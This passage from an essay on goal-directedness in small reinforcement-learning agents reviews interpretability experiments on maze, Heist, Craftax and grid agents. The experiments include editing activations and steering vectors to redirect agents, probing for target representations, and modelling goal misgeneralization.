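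Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measurements show only how well a modelling framework fits a system. That seems right, but how well it fits can still be a fact. Once the observer has chosen the candidate goals, the rival explanations and the test levels, anyone who does the calculation will get the same number, and a policy can score badly.

A low score can also result from a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully. Full use scores 1 and random performance scores 0, so a model can be fully goal-directed and still fail a task that is too hard for it. The method works because the researchers assign the task and can test the necessary abilities separately. It would be harder to apply to CoinRun, where both the goal and the ability to recognize a moved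 coin are in dispute.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) tests a language model that had to reach a goal square on a grid. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. They also decoded a rough map from the model's activations, showing where the model represented itself and the goal, and its moves broadly agreed with that map. Such maps can help to distinguish a wrong belief about the grid from a wrong aim. However, the robot policies that ignored their instructions also encoded the requested target, so encoding a target doesn't show that a policy is pursuing it.

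### A reflex and a planner with the same score

On the original five-by-five level, the reflex, the planner and the lookup table all move right four times. Only that sequence reaches the right end of the row in four moves, so all three get the maximum MEG score for reaching it, $4 \ln 4 \approx 5.5$, although only the planner stores that position as a destination.

A wall in the middle cell distinguishes the reflex from the planner, but only if the observer keeps the goal fixed. If each player has six moves, the planner scores 6.2 for reaching the right end, below the maximum of 8.3 because it has eight equally short routes to choose from. The reflex takes one step, pushes against the wall and scores almost zero. But if the observer searches for the best-fitting goal again, the reflex scores the full 8.3 for the goal of spending as much time as possible in the second cell, since pushing against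 the wall is the only way to stay there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest looking for goals that still predict behaviour when the situation changes. By that standard, reaching the right end describes the planner well but not the reflex.

A goal can predict the player's moves on every possible level without corresponding to a separate part of the player. A table of all 419 million of the planner's moves would match the planner's score on every level under any behavioural test, but only the planner can be redirected by changing a single value.

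A network with 3.5 million parameters is too small to store an arbitrary table of that size. If it navigates well on a vast range of mazes, it must compute its moves in a more compact way, so a high score across many levels is good evidence of general skill. It is much weaker evidence that this skill uses a target stored in a separate variable. A network could have a compact routine that only finds the way to the top right corner, with the corner built into every layer. Its behaviour would look just as goal-directed, but there would be no single value that could be changed to give it a different target.

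## Can the maze network's target be edited without harming its navigation?

The maze network steers a mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others, and researchers have sent the mouse elsewhere by changing a single number inside the network. This makes the network a better candidate than the CoinRun agent for having a separate goal component. But the edits work only for some destinations, and they may change where the network represents the cheese as being, rather than its goal.

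### A family of maze networks

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of maze networks, varying where the cheese could appear. It was always in the top right corner for one network and somewhere in a square region around that corner for the others. The largest regions were about 15 cells wide on a 25 by 25 grid. They then tested the networks on mazes with cheese anywhere. The wider the training region, the more often the mouse reached the cheese, but the networks kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because with a wide region the corner is no longer a reliable place to find the reward. Many mazes are smaller than the full grid, so a region 15 cells wide covers some of them completely. Yet even the network trained on that region occasionally took the mouse up and to the right instead of to the cheese.

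Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with a region of 5 by 5 cells. The mouse still had to find the cheese after reaching the corner, so training pushed this network to respond to the cheese as well as to the corner. For the networks trained with regions only one or two cells wide, going to the corner was nearly enough, and they largely ignored cheese outside the top right of the maze. In CoinRun, running to the right-hand end would have collected every coin in training.

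### What predicts the mouse's choice

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two cells. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same and then split at a cell that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the network on 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the familiar 5-by-5 region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is also how often someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right.

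The group then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and tested it on mazes that they had not used for the fitting. With three features, it predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

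The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was longer. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than a percentage point. In one maze described by Mini and colleagues, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares for cheese further from the corner.

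A planner trying to reach the cheese quickly would ignore its straight-line distance from the decision square, because only steps delay the reward. If straight-line distance matters among mazes with the same number of steps, then the network is responding to how close the cheese looks, even when walls make it a long walk away. Mini and colleagues found such an effect, but it is the least secure of the three. Straight-line distance and the number of steps tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 mazes, straight-line distance did not improve the predictions. When the group repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, the effect had the expected direction in nine, was zero in three and was reversed in one.

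Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one. The regression is good evidence that the mouse's destination depends on the maze in a regular way. Calling this several goals is partly a choice of description, since one could also write a single reward function that values cheese less the further it is from the corner. A simpler description, in which the cheese and the corner each have a fixed value that shrinks with every step needed to reach them, fails because the straight-line distance between them should then have made no difference, and it did. In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner and settles in a dead end some way below the corner.

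The mouse does more than habitually press "up" and "right", because it still gets to the corner of random mazes where the route often leads left or down. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tested this with a maze where the mouse could go up but the useful first move was left. The network chose left with a probability of 96%. This is only one maze, but a similar detour would help to show whether the CoinRun agent has a destination.

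Trim and Grayston also considered whether the mouse might go to the corner first and then to the cheese. They put the mouse in the corner, with a simple path leading left to the cheese. The network gave "down" a probability of about 51% and "left" less than 10%, so the mouse did not seem to head for the cheese once it had reached the corner.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To find where the network represented the cheese, Mini and colleagues gave it the same maze with and without cheese and checked which activations changed. They concentrated on a layer of 128 channels about halfway through the network. Peli Grietzer, one of the group, noticed that one of the affected channels, channel 55, had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly less inclined to go to the cheese, and its behaviour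 did not otherwise seem to change. By moving the cheese around, the group found eleven channels whose activations followed it.

A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting what the mouse does, so Mini and colleagues tested the eleven channels by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the eleven channels' values, and inserted them into the network while it processed the first maze. If these channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should behave as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

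Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at the decision square in 40% of cases. The preferred move also changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Moving the cheese often leaves the best move unchanged, so the 40% figure was expected to be well below 100%. But the 11% figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they probably carry other information too.

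An average over every open square in 30 mazes gave weaker results.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The percentages are average changes in move probabilities. As Mini and colleagues predicted, the cheese's position matters only for the eleven channels that track it. But about 70% of the effect of swapping those channels remains when the cheese stays in the same place. They acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if their account were entirely right, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the moves. An average can also hide large changes at a few important squares, since most squares are in corridors where the mouse has little to decide. The result at the decision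 squares is therefore more informative, though it also shows that the eleven channels do not track only the cheese's position.

### Moving the target with one number

If the position of a peak in channel 55 affects where the mouse goes, adding a peak should steer the mouse. Without retraining the network, Mini and colleagues changed one activation out of 32,768, setting it to +5.5 in that channel, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

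To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. For a target $t$ steps from the start, they multiplied the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route and took the $t$-th root:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

On mazes of 13 by 13 cells, editing channel 55 alone gave an average probability of 0.647 per step. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value in each, gave 0.695. The chance of completing a whole route without a mistake is much lower. If each move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would make all ten correctly only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695. It could still arrive after a few wrong turns, so its chance of eventually getting there is higher.

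The edits worked best for targets near the route from the bottom left, where the mouse starts, to the top right. For targets further from that route, the edits still made the mouse more likely to head for the target, but it often went somewhere else. Mini and colleagues guessed informally that editing about eleven activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. The researchers infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find.

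Path probability does not measure navigation separately from the choice of target. The score is low whether the mouse gets lost or navigates competently to the top right corner instead of the target. The examples suggest that it usually did the latter. When the group copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right corner, so the edit had failed to give it a new destination but had not harmed its ability to navigate.

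Mini and colleagues point out that the network might have used the cheese's position to work out where the top right corner was. In that case, showing the cheese in one place in channel 55 and another in channel 88 could have badly confused its navigation. But when they edited a single channel and left the other ten showing the real cheese, the mouse still found its way around. The evidence that navigation survives comes mostly from watching the mouse. A more careful test would count how often the mouse walks into dead ends or turns back, whatever its destination, with and without the edit.

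Channel 55 therefore gives a representational factorization for only some targets, mostly towards the top right, whereas the grid planner's stored destination $g$ gave one for every cell.

### Vectors that work in only one direction

The same group also edited all 32,768 activations in the layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times, and took the difference:

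$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{maze with cheese}) - A(\text{maze without cheese}).$$

They then subtracted this fixed pattern, the cheese vector, from the activations at every later step. At the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the mouse must act as if there were none. Mini and colleagues found that the same pattern usually worked after the mouse had moved too, which was not guaranteed because the activations are then different. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect depends on the particular pattern.

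However, adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. If so, subtracting it stops the network from detecting the cheese there, and adding it changes nothing because the network already detects the cheese. This would also explain why a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two cells of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. In a few it did not, so subtracting the vector mostly, but not only, hides the cheese.

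Alex Turner, who supervised the study, found a second vector that attracts the mouse to the top right corner. The open part of a maze often doesn't reach the extreme top right, and Grietzer had noticed that the corner attracts the mouse more strongly when there is a path all the way there. So Turner copied a maze, added such a path to the copy, and subtracted the network's activations for the original from its activations for the copy. Adding the resulting vector to the activations in the original maze drew the mouse to the corner, including in mazes where it would otherwise have stopped in a dead end. Subtracting the vector did not make the corner less attractive, and Turner wrote that he did not know why.

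Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. But this alone doesn't explain why subtracting the vector has little effect, since subtraction should then lower the priority. A better guess may be that the vector works like the cheese vector and represents something that is either present or absent, in this case an open path to the extreme top right. The original maze has no such path, so subtracting the vector would have nothing to remove. The network's design could also produce this one-way effect. The next few layers replace many negative activations with zero, so pushing an activation further below zero may change little. No experiment directly supports either explanation.

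The top-right vector from one maze often works in others. But when Turner took it from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse navigated competently to the middle instead of the corner. A small maze fills only part of the grid, so its top right corner may be near the middle of a larger maze. If so, the vector represents a place on the screen more than the general idea of a top right corner.

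Turner also combined the two edits, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that each attraction has at least partly its own representation, because two edits to a single shared variable for "the place to go" might be expected to interfere with each other. At 20 times its normal strength, however, the top-right vector stopped attracting the mouse to the corner and made it more likely to go down or left.

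Turner also tried the cheese vector on the networks trained with cheese in other regions. It worked in every network that ever detoured toward cheese, though the evidence for the 2-by-2 network was ambiguous. The network trained with cheese in a single cell never made such detours, so the vector had no behaviour to remove.

### Does channel 55 represent a belief or a desire?

When Mini and colleagues first published these results, they described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader objected that the channel might just encode a belief about where the cheese is, because moving the cheese should change the mouse's information about it, not its desire for it. On this view, editing the channel changes where the mouse believes the cheese is while leaving its desire for cheese intact.

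Turner replied that changing the network's representation of where the cheese is is one way of changing its cheese-seeking motivation. By "motivation", Turner meant the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place in the maze, which is the cheese's location if there is any cheese. Any motivation must eventually consist of simple operations that are not motivations themselves, so it is no surprise that one of them only records a position. Grietzer added that different channels seem to move the mouse toward the cheese under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. A belief about the cheese would more naturally be a single record used by the rest of the network.

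The reader accepted that motivations must reduce to simpler things, but still expected that in practice, changing the values of an agent that makes complicated plans would control it more reliably than changing one of its beliefs. The effects of changing a belief would be hard to predict. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not reliably control such an agent, and was more interested in how motivations form than in redirecting advanced systems this way.

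Turner's definition makes channel 55 part of a motivation whatever the experiments show, so the definition doesn't answer the reader's question. But the question has testable consequences. A planner could have one variable for where the cheese is and another for where the mouse is going, which may be the cheese or the corner. Editing either variable could redirect the mouse, but the two edits would have different effects in other situations.

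| Test | Channel 55 records where the cheese is | Channel 55 records where the mouse is going | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cheese where the mouse ignores it | The peak stays on the cheese | The peak moves to the corner | The peak seems to stay on the cheese |
| Edit the channel to show a place where the mouse would ignore real cheese | The mouse ignores the edit | The mouse goes there | The mouse usually ignores it, though the edit has some influence |
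| Train the network to avoid cheese, then add a peak | The mouse keeps away from the peak | The mouse goes to the peak | None from these studies |

The results favour the reader's view that the channels record the cheese's position rather than the mouse's destination. The channels follow the cheese around the maze, apparently even to places where the mouse usually doesn't go to it. When the group copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse didn't go to that position, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. If the channels recorded the destination, the mouse should have gone there anyway. Something later in the network evidently uses the cheese's position to determine whether the mouse will go to it, and that later part would be a better candidate for the goal component.

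The test with a network trained to avoid cheese would be the most direct, because it would separate representing the cheese's position from moving toward it. The two are hard to distinguish in the existing network because approaching the cheese is the only known use for its position. Retraining might change what the channel represents, so a researcher would first need to check that the peak still followed the cheese.

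Another reader proposed finding the boundary by computing a cheese vector at every layer. Subtracting the vector from the input image erases the cheese, and subtracting it in the early layers should have a similar effect as long as those layers are still processing the image. The layer where subtraction stops working would be where the network starts to plan. This is a useful experiment, but subtraction could also fail for other reasons. For example, activations in the later layers may change so much as the mouse moves that no fixed vector can cancel the cheese.

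If channel 55 does record the cheese's position, the maze network still represents the cheese halfway through its layers, even in places where the mouse tends to ignore it. A failure to see the cheese therefore doesn't fully explain why the mouse goes to the corner, whereas in CoinRun the agent may simply have failed to recognize the moved coin. Trim and Grayston found something similar when they mapped which parts of the image influenced the next move. In one maze, where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top right edge, the cheese strongly influenced the move, yet the mouse set off in the opposite direction.

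### A signal to go up

In 2023, another researcher examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, just before the layers that turn its output into moves. The researcher made pairs of mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese went up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels that responded very differently to the two. The activations in channel 121 added up to about 37 when the path went up and about 2 when it went right. Channel 73 responded similarly to "right", and other channels seemed to correspond to "down", "left" or a combination of directions.

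When the cheese was in the familiar 5-by-5 region, a total above 30 in channel 121 meant the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the channel was often high because the way to the corner was up. The mouse still went up in about 95% of these cases, and it usually missed the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern. When it was high at a decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time, whether or not the cheese was in the familiar region. Right led to the cheese in 98% of cases when the cheese was in that region, but when it was elsewhere, right led to the cheese in about a third of cases and to the corner in about two thirds.

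The final layers therefore seem to treat these signals the same way in familiar and unfamiliar mazes. The destination the signals lead to does change, and that must depend on something earlier in the network.

To check that channel 121 influences the mouse, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 cells with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. The edit turned a failure into a success in 15.7% of mazes and a success into a failure in 3.5%.

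This shows that the channel affects the mouse's moves, but not that the edit gave the mouse a better goal. The researcher chose mazes where the mouse rarely needs to go up, so almost anything that discourages it from going up should help. The same edit would presumably do harm if the cheese were at the top. The edit could be compared with leaving the network alone and just lowering the probability of "up" in its output. If that worked equally well, the 12-point improvement would not be evidence about how the network represents goals.

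Channel 121 also makes a clean split between goal and capability look less likely, at least in this part of the network. A high value favors going up, whether for the cheese or for the corner. By the last convolutional layer, the network has already combined the target with the route, so changing the channel can only make one direction more or less likely. Halfway through the network, researchers can edit the cheese's position, but the activations there don't yet determine whether the mouse will go to it. The network must select the cheese or the corner and compute the route somewhere between these two layers.

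The researcher hypothesizes that many separate components of the network each respond to some feature of the maze and push for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner. The final layers would then add up these pushes. If so, the destination is only the result of that sum, and the network has no variable for where the mouse is going. Setting 16 of the most important channels to zero in one maze changed many of the mouse's moves, but it would still have gone to the cheese, so the information about where to go is at least spread widely.

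Alternatively, the network could first select the cheese or the corner and then use the same route-finding process for both. Channel 121 would look the same in that case, because it would be high whenever the route to the selected place led up. Turner's finding that the two vectors have roughly additive effects fits the first hypothesis better, but it does not exclude a selection stage that weighs the two attractions against each other.

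To find such a stage, researchers could search the layers between channel 55 and channel 121 for a channel, or a pattern across channels, that shows whichever place the mouse is heading for, the cheese or the corner. They would then have to edit it to show a third place, preferably one where the mouse ignores real cheese, such as the bottom right. If the mouse went there by the shortest route, the network would have a target that is separate from its navigation. Trim and Grayston tried to sort the activations in channel 55's layer into meaningful groups and found them much harder to interpret than those in the earliest layers, so searching the layers after it will probably be difficult.

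## What happens when a small policy has several possible targets?

The maze network had only one kind of target, so it was hard to tell whether an edit changed where the network represented the cheese or where the mouse was going. Games with several kinds of object allow a better test. Suppose a player stands at a crossroads with a different object at the end of each arm. If its policy has a goal component, some part of the network should change with the object the player is heading for and stay the same when only the walls change. The network should also use the same route-finding for every object. Changing the goal component to match another object should then send the player there as directly as it went to the first.

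A policy can visit several objects without having a separate goal component. It might have a separate routine for each object, or the player might go to whichever object the network's filters respond to most strongly. A network without memory responds only to the current picture, so anything in it that seems to track its target may just reflect what the picture shows.

### The same channels for every key

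In 2026, a researcher at the University of Cape Town ran this kind of test on a network trained to play Heist. The keys that open the way to the gem always come in the same order (blue, green, then red), though some levels have fewer keys. The network has five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the maze network, and it solved nearly every level after about 800 million training steps.

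The researcher first recorded the network's activations as the player walked through a T-shaped maze, and swapped the object at the end of one arm at each step. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels, and their average activations rose and fell together over the course of a walk, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the later convolutional layers. The network did not have separate channels for the blue key and the gem, comparable to the eleven channels that followed the cheese in the maze network.

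If the level of activation indicates the target, shifting the level might change the target. The researcher built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, then added the same number to every activation in a layer. Without the edit, the player went to the blue key first 93% of the time. With 4.8 added in a late layer called conv4a, it went to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 in that layer sent it to the red key only 52% of the time, but adding 0.3 in an earlier layer, conv2a, sent it there 75% of the time. The highest rate for the gem was 50%, from an edit to the first layer. The player usually still reached one of the objects, although the largest edits in either direction made it more likely to collect nothing.

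Some channels also had strongly negative activations along the parts of the maze that the player still had to visit, and these rose to near zero once it had collected the object there. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 at the end. When the researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the player went to the fourth arm every time. The player still avoided the zeroed arms when the researcher shuffled the objects, so the edit acts on places rather than kinds of object. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

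### What the offset changes

The switch from blue to green redirects the player more cleanly than most of the edits to the maze network, and it is good evidence that one set of navigation skills serves at least two targets. It is less clear that the edit changes a goal. The researcher's explanation is that activations become less negative as the player collects things, so raising them all imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one comes next. If so, the rule "blue, green, red, gem" is unchanged, and the edit only alters which stage the network registers. The edit would then change a belief, much like putting the cheese in the wrong place in the maze network's input.

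If higher activations mean a later stage, as this explanation holds, lowering them should not send the player to the red key. The researcher is unsure why it does. Unlike with the grid planner's $g$, there is also no way to know in advance which offset will produce which target.

The researcher also warns that the offsets push the network into states it doesn't reach in ordinary play, so they may redirect the player by a different mechanism from the one that normally selects a target. Zeroing is less likely to do this, since zero is within the normal range. Most of the results come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The negative regions also appeared in other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed.

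A fixed offset can also change a player's choices without changing its goal. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained a policy on a small grid with two routes to the same square. They recorded some runs and calculated, for each move, which change in the activations would have made that move more likely. They weighted these changes by whether the run took the upper route, and averaged them into one pattern. Adding this pattern to the activations raised the probability of taking the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82, while the average path grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps. Random patterns had almost no effect. The player's destination stayed the same, so an edit that changes a choice and leaves competence intact does not necessarily act on a goal component.

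### Reading the target from the activations

The researcher also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a layer's activations. One probe was trained to predict the player's current target, and another the direction of its next move. The table below lists the convolutional layers first, then the fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer.

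| Layer | Target identified | Direction identified |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| conv2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| conv3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| conv4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The researcher concludes that the network works in two stages, first identifying the target and then planning how to reach it. The fall in the first column supports this, but the second column fits it less well. The direction probe is already close to its best score at conv3a, so the network seems to work out directions well before the fully connected layers. Both probes score at chance in the last layer, which is odd if that layer helps produce the moves. A low score may therefore mean only that the probe was too simple.

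A probe can score highly even if the network has no separate representation of its target. In Heist, the keys still on the screen determine the next target, so a probe would identify it almost perfectly from a network that only kept a list of the remaining keys. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* trained a network with 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and used probes to predict what the player would gather, craft or achieve next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observations, because the player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Using the probes' patterns as steering vectors did not change what the player pursued.

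In Heist, one could run the probes on a later layer while an offset steers the player to the green key and the blue key is still on the screen. If the probes decoded green, that would be better evidence that the layer represents a target and not just a list of keys.

The Craftax author had more success with the weights, training copies of the network further on new rewards, such as one for killing cows or one for making torches, and then transplanting only the most-changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Transplanting the weights for two rewards together mostly produced a player that pursued both. But each set of weights was specific to one reward, and the author found no common setting that could be changed to give the player a new target. The author calls this "goal-conditioned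 reflexes". A higher score can come from a changed goal or from greater skill, so the transplanted weights may also have made the player better at killing cows or making torches.

Retraining can redirect a small network quickly, even when nobody knows what changed inside it. In *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent*, a player on a four-by-four grid was rewarded for fetching either a purple key or a blue one, with the target switching every 15 rounds of play. At first the network needed more than 15 rounds to learn either task, but later it relearned each within 15, across ten training runs. The author guesses that the network has a modular representation of the goal, but had not yet looked for one. The result supports a factorization by tuning, but it would also fit a network that keeps its ability to see keys and dodge the obstacle while relearning which colour to approach.

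### One score for each object

A player's behaviour also reveals more when it has several possible targets, because an observer can check whether its choices are consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a single object, such as a red cross, in random eight-by-eight mazes. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. Twelve agents had one stage of training, 96 had two, and another 190 also had a worthless distractor object in the maze at some stage.

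Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Training had never asked the agents to choose between two rewarding objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and modelled the choices by

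$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}.$$

Under this model, an agent that usually chooses a cross over a ring and a ring over a diamond must choose the cross over the diamond even more reliably. The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Describing the agents' choices with 24 scores is more compact than listing 276 separate preferences, so describing these agents as having preferences meets the standard of a real pattern. This doesn't show that the network stores or compares the scores. If each object attracts the player with a strength that depends only on how the object looks, orderly choices follow automatically. The scores also mix pursuit with skill. If the agent tends to reach neither object when a particular object is present,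 that object gets a low score, whether the agent ignores it or gets lost.

Early training left lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds afterwards, although the second stage never rewarded either. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross mainly came to value red more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In Brown and Young's training curves, the reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered rapidly, which suggests that the agents kept their ability to navigate. When the new goal shared a feature that the agent already pursued, the reward sometimes didn't drop. If the agent had a single slot for its goal, as the grid planner does, training on the red cross should have removed the preference for blue things and diamonds. Retraining seems instead to add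 targets to those the agent already pursues.

### Ten numbers that stand in for a network

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network of 4.8 million parameters with an imaginary learner that has only ten adjustable numbers, $w$. There are ten because the objects have ten features between them, four colours and six shapes. A list $\phi$ describes each object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. The learner values the object at

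$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

and, if it is the only object in the maze, reaches it with probability $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$. The table of numbers $S$ is the same for every agent. It controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature spills over to others.

To simulate a stage of training, the method adjusts $w$ in 100 small steps to increase

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. This second term stops the value from growing for ever. Without a distractor, the value settles at $v = 1/\tau$ if the simulation runs long enough. Brown and Young's fitted $\tau$ of 0.698 puts that at 1.43, or about an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

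A simplified example shows how the model reproduces the effects of early training. Suppose all features are learned equally fast, with no spillover between them, $w$ starts at zero, and the goal's value must reach 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 1 each. When training moves on to a red cross, red already contributes 1, so red and cross gain only 0.5 each.

| Feature | After the red diamond | After the red diamond, then the red cross | After the red cross only |
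|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The value of diamonds persists because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Crosses gain little value because red already supplies half of what is needed. Geometrically, each stage moves $w$ to the nearest point that satisfies the new goal. With the fitted $S$, an agent learns the value of crosses about twice as fast as that of red and two and a half times as fast as that of diamonds, so most of what it learns from a red cross is about its shape.

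The model has 57 fitted constants: the 55 entries of $S$ that can differ from zero, $\tau$, and a starting value for $w$. When Brown and Young fitted them only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the choices of agents with two, with an average error of 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the last stage and 0.378 for a uniform guess. On the full set of agents, however, a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model (0.153 against 0.151), so what an agent trained on matters much more than the order of its training.

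The ten numbers are fitted to behaviour, without using any of the network's activations or weights. The method computes $w$ from a list of the objects an agent trained on, and it chooses the constants so that the predicted choices match the observed ones. The numbers don't have a unique meaning within the model, because one can blend them and change $S$ to compensate, leaving the predictions the same. Brown and Young settle this by requiring the entries of $S$ below the diagonal to be zero, and they found that eight numbers work as well as ten. The value the model assigns to a feature, such as being a cross, is better defined. A researcher could check whether anything inside the 298 networks rises and falls with it, and whether changing that thing changes the player's choice.

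### The yellow gem and the red line

Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, but an earlier maze experiment had found the opposite. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, with no positional cue to help it choose. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. If the designers had wanted it to collect lines, this would count as goal misgeneralization.

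Part of this apparent preference for yellow came from the way the game shrinks its images. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that reducing the image to 64 by 64 pixels made lines disappear about 50% of the time and gems about 20%. If the two disappear independently, a player with no preference, which goes to whichever object is visible and otherwise picks at random, would choose the gem about 65% of the time. That is well below 89%, so some preference remains. They also found the preference in a simplified maze where both objects were always visible.

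They trained 100 agents in this simpler maze, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They used episode length to measure skill separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random agent took about 96. They also tested agents with an invisible second object, which the agents stepped on about 20% of the time on the way to the line. An agent that reaches one object 80% of the time may therefore always be heading for it and step on the other only by accident.

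Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. This is probably because the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A network can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one, and training favours neither. A network that relies on the green grid will respond to a yellow gem or a green line but not to a red line. With all backgrounds black, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line. Shape probably accounts for some of the rest, since one agent preferred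 the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

So the random seed can change which target an agent pursues without reducing its skill. This shows that preference and skill vary independently across networks, but not that either has its own place inside a network. The seed seems to affect a detector. An agent that passes the red line may barely detect it, in which case it isn't weighing one target against another. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to using more seeds, but some of the choices their model fails to predict may be due to chance in training.

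### Collecting keys that open nothing

In Keys and Chests, the objects differ in function as well as appearance. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. When Langosco and colleagues moved the agent from levels with spare chests to levels with spare keys, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the inventory, in the top right corner of the screen.

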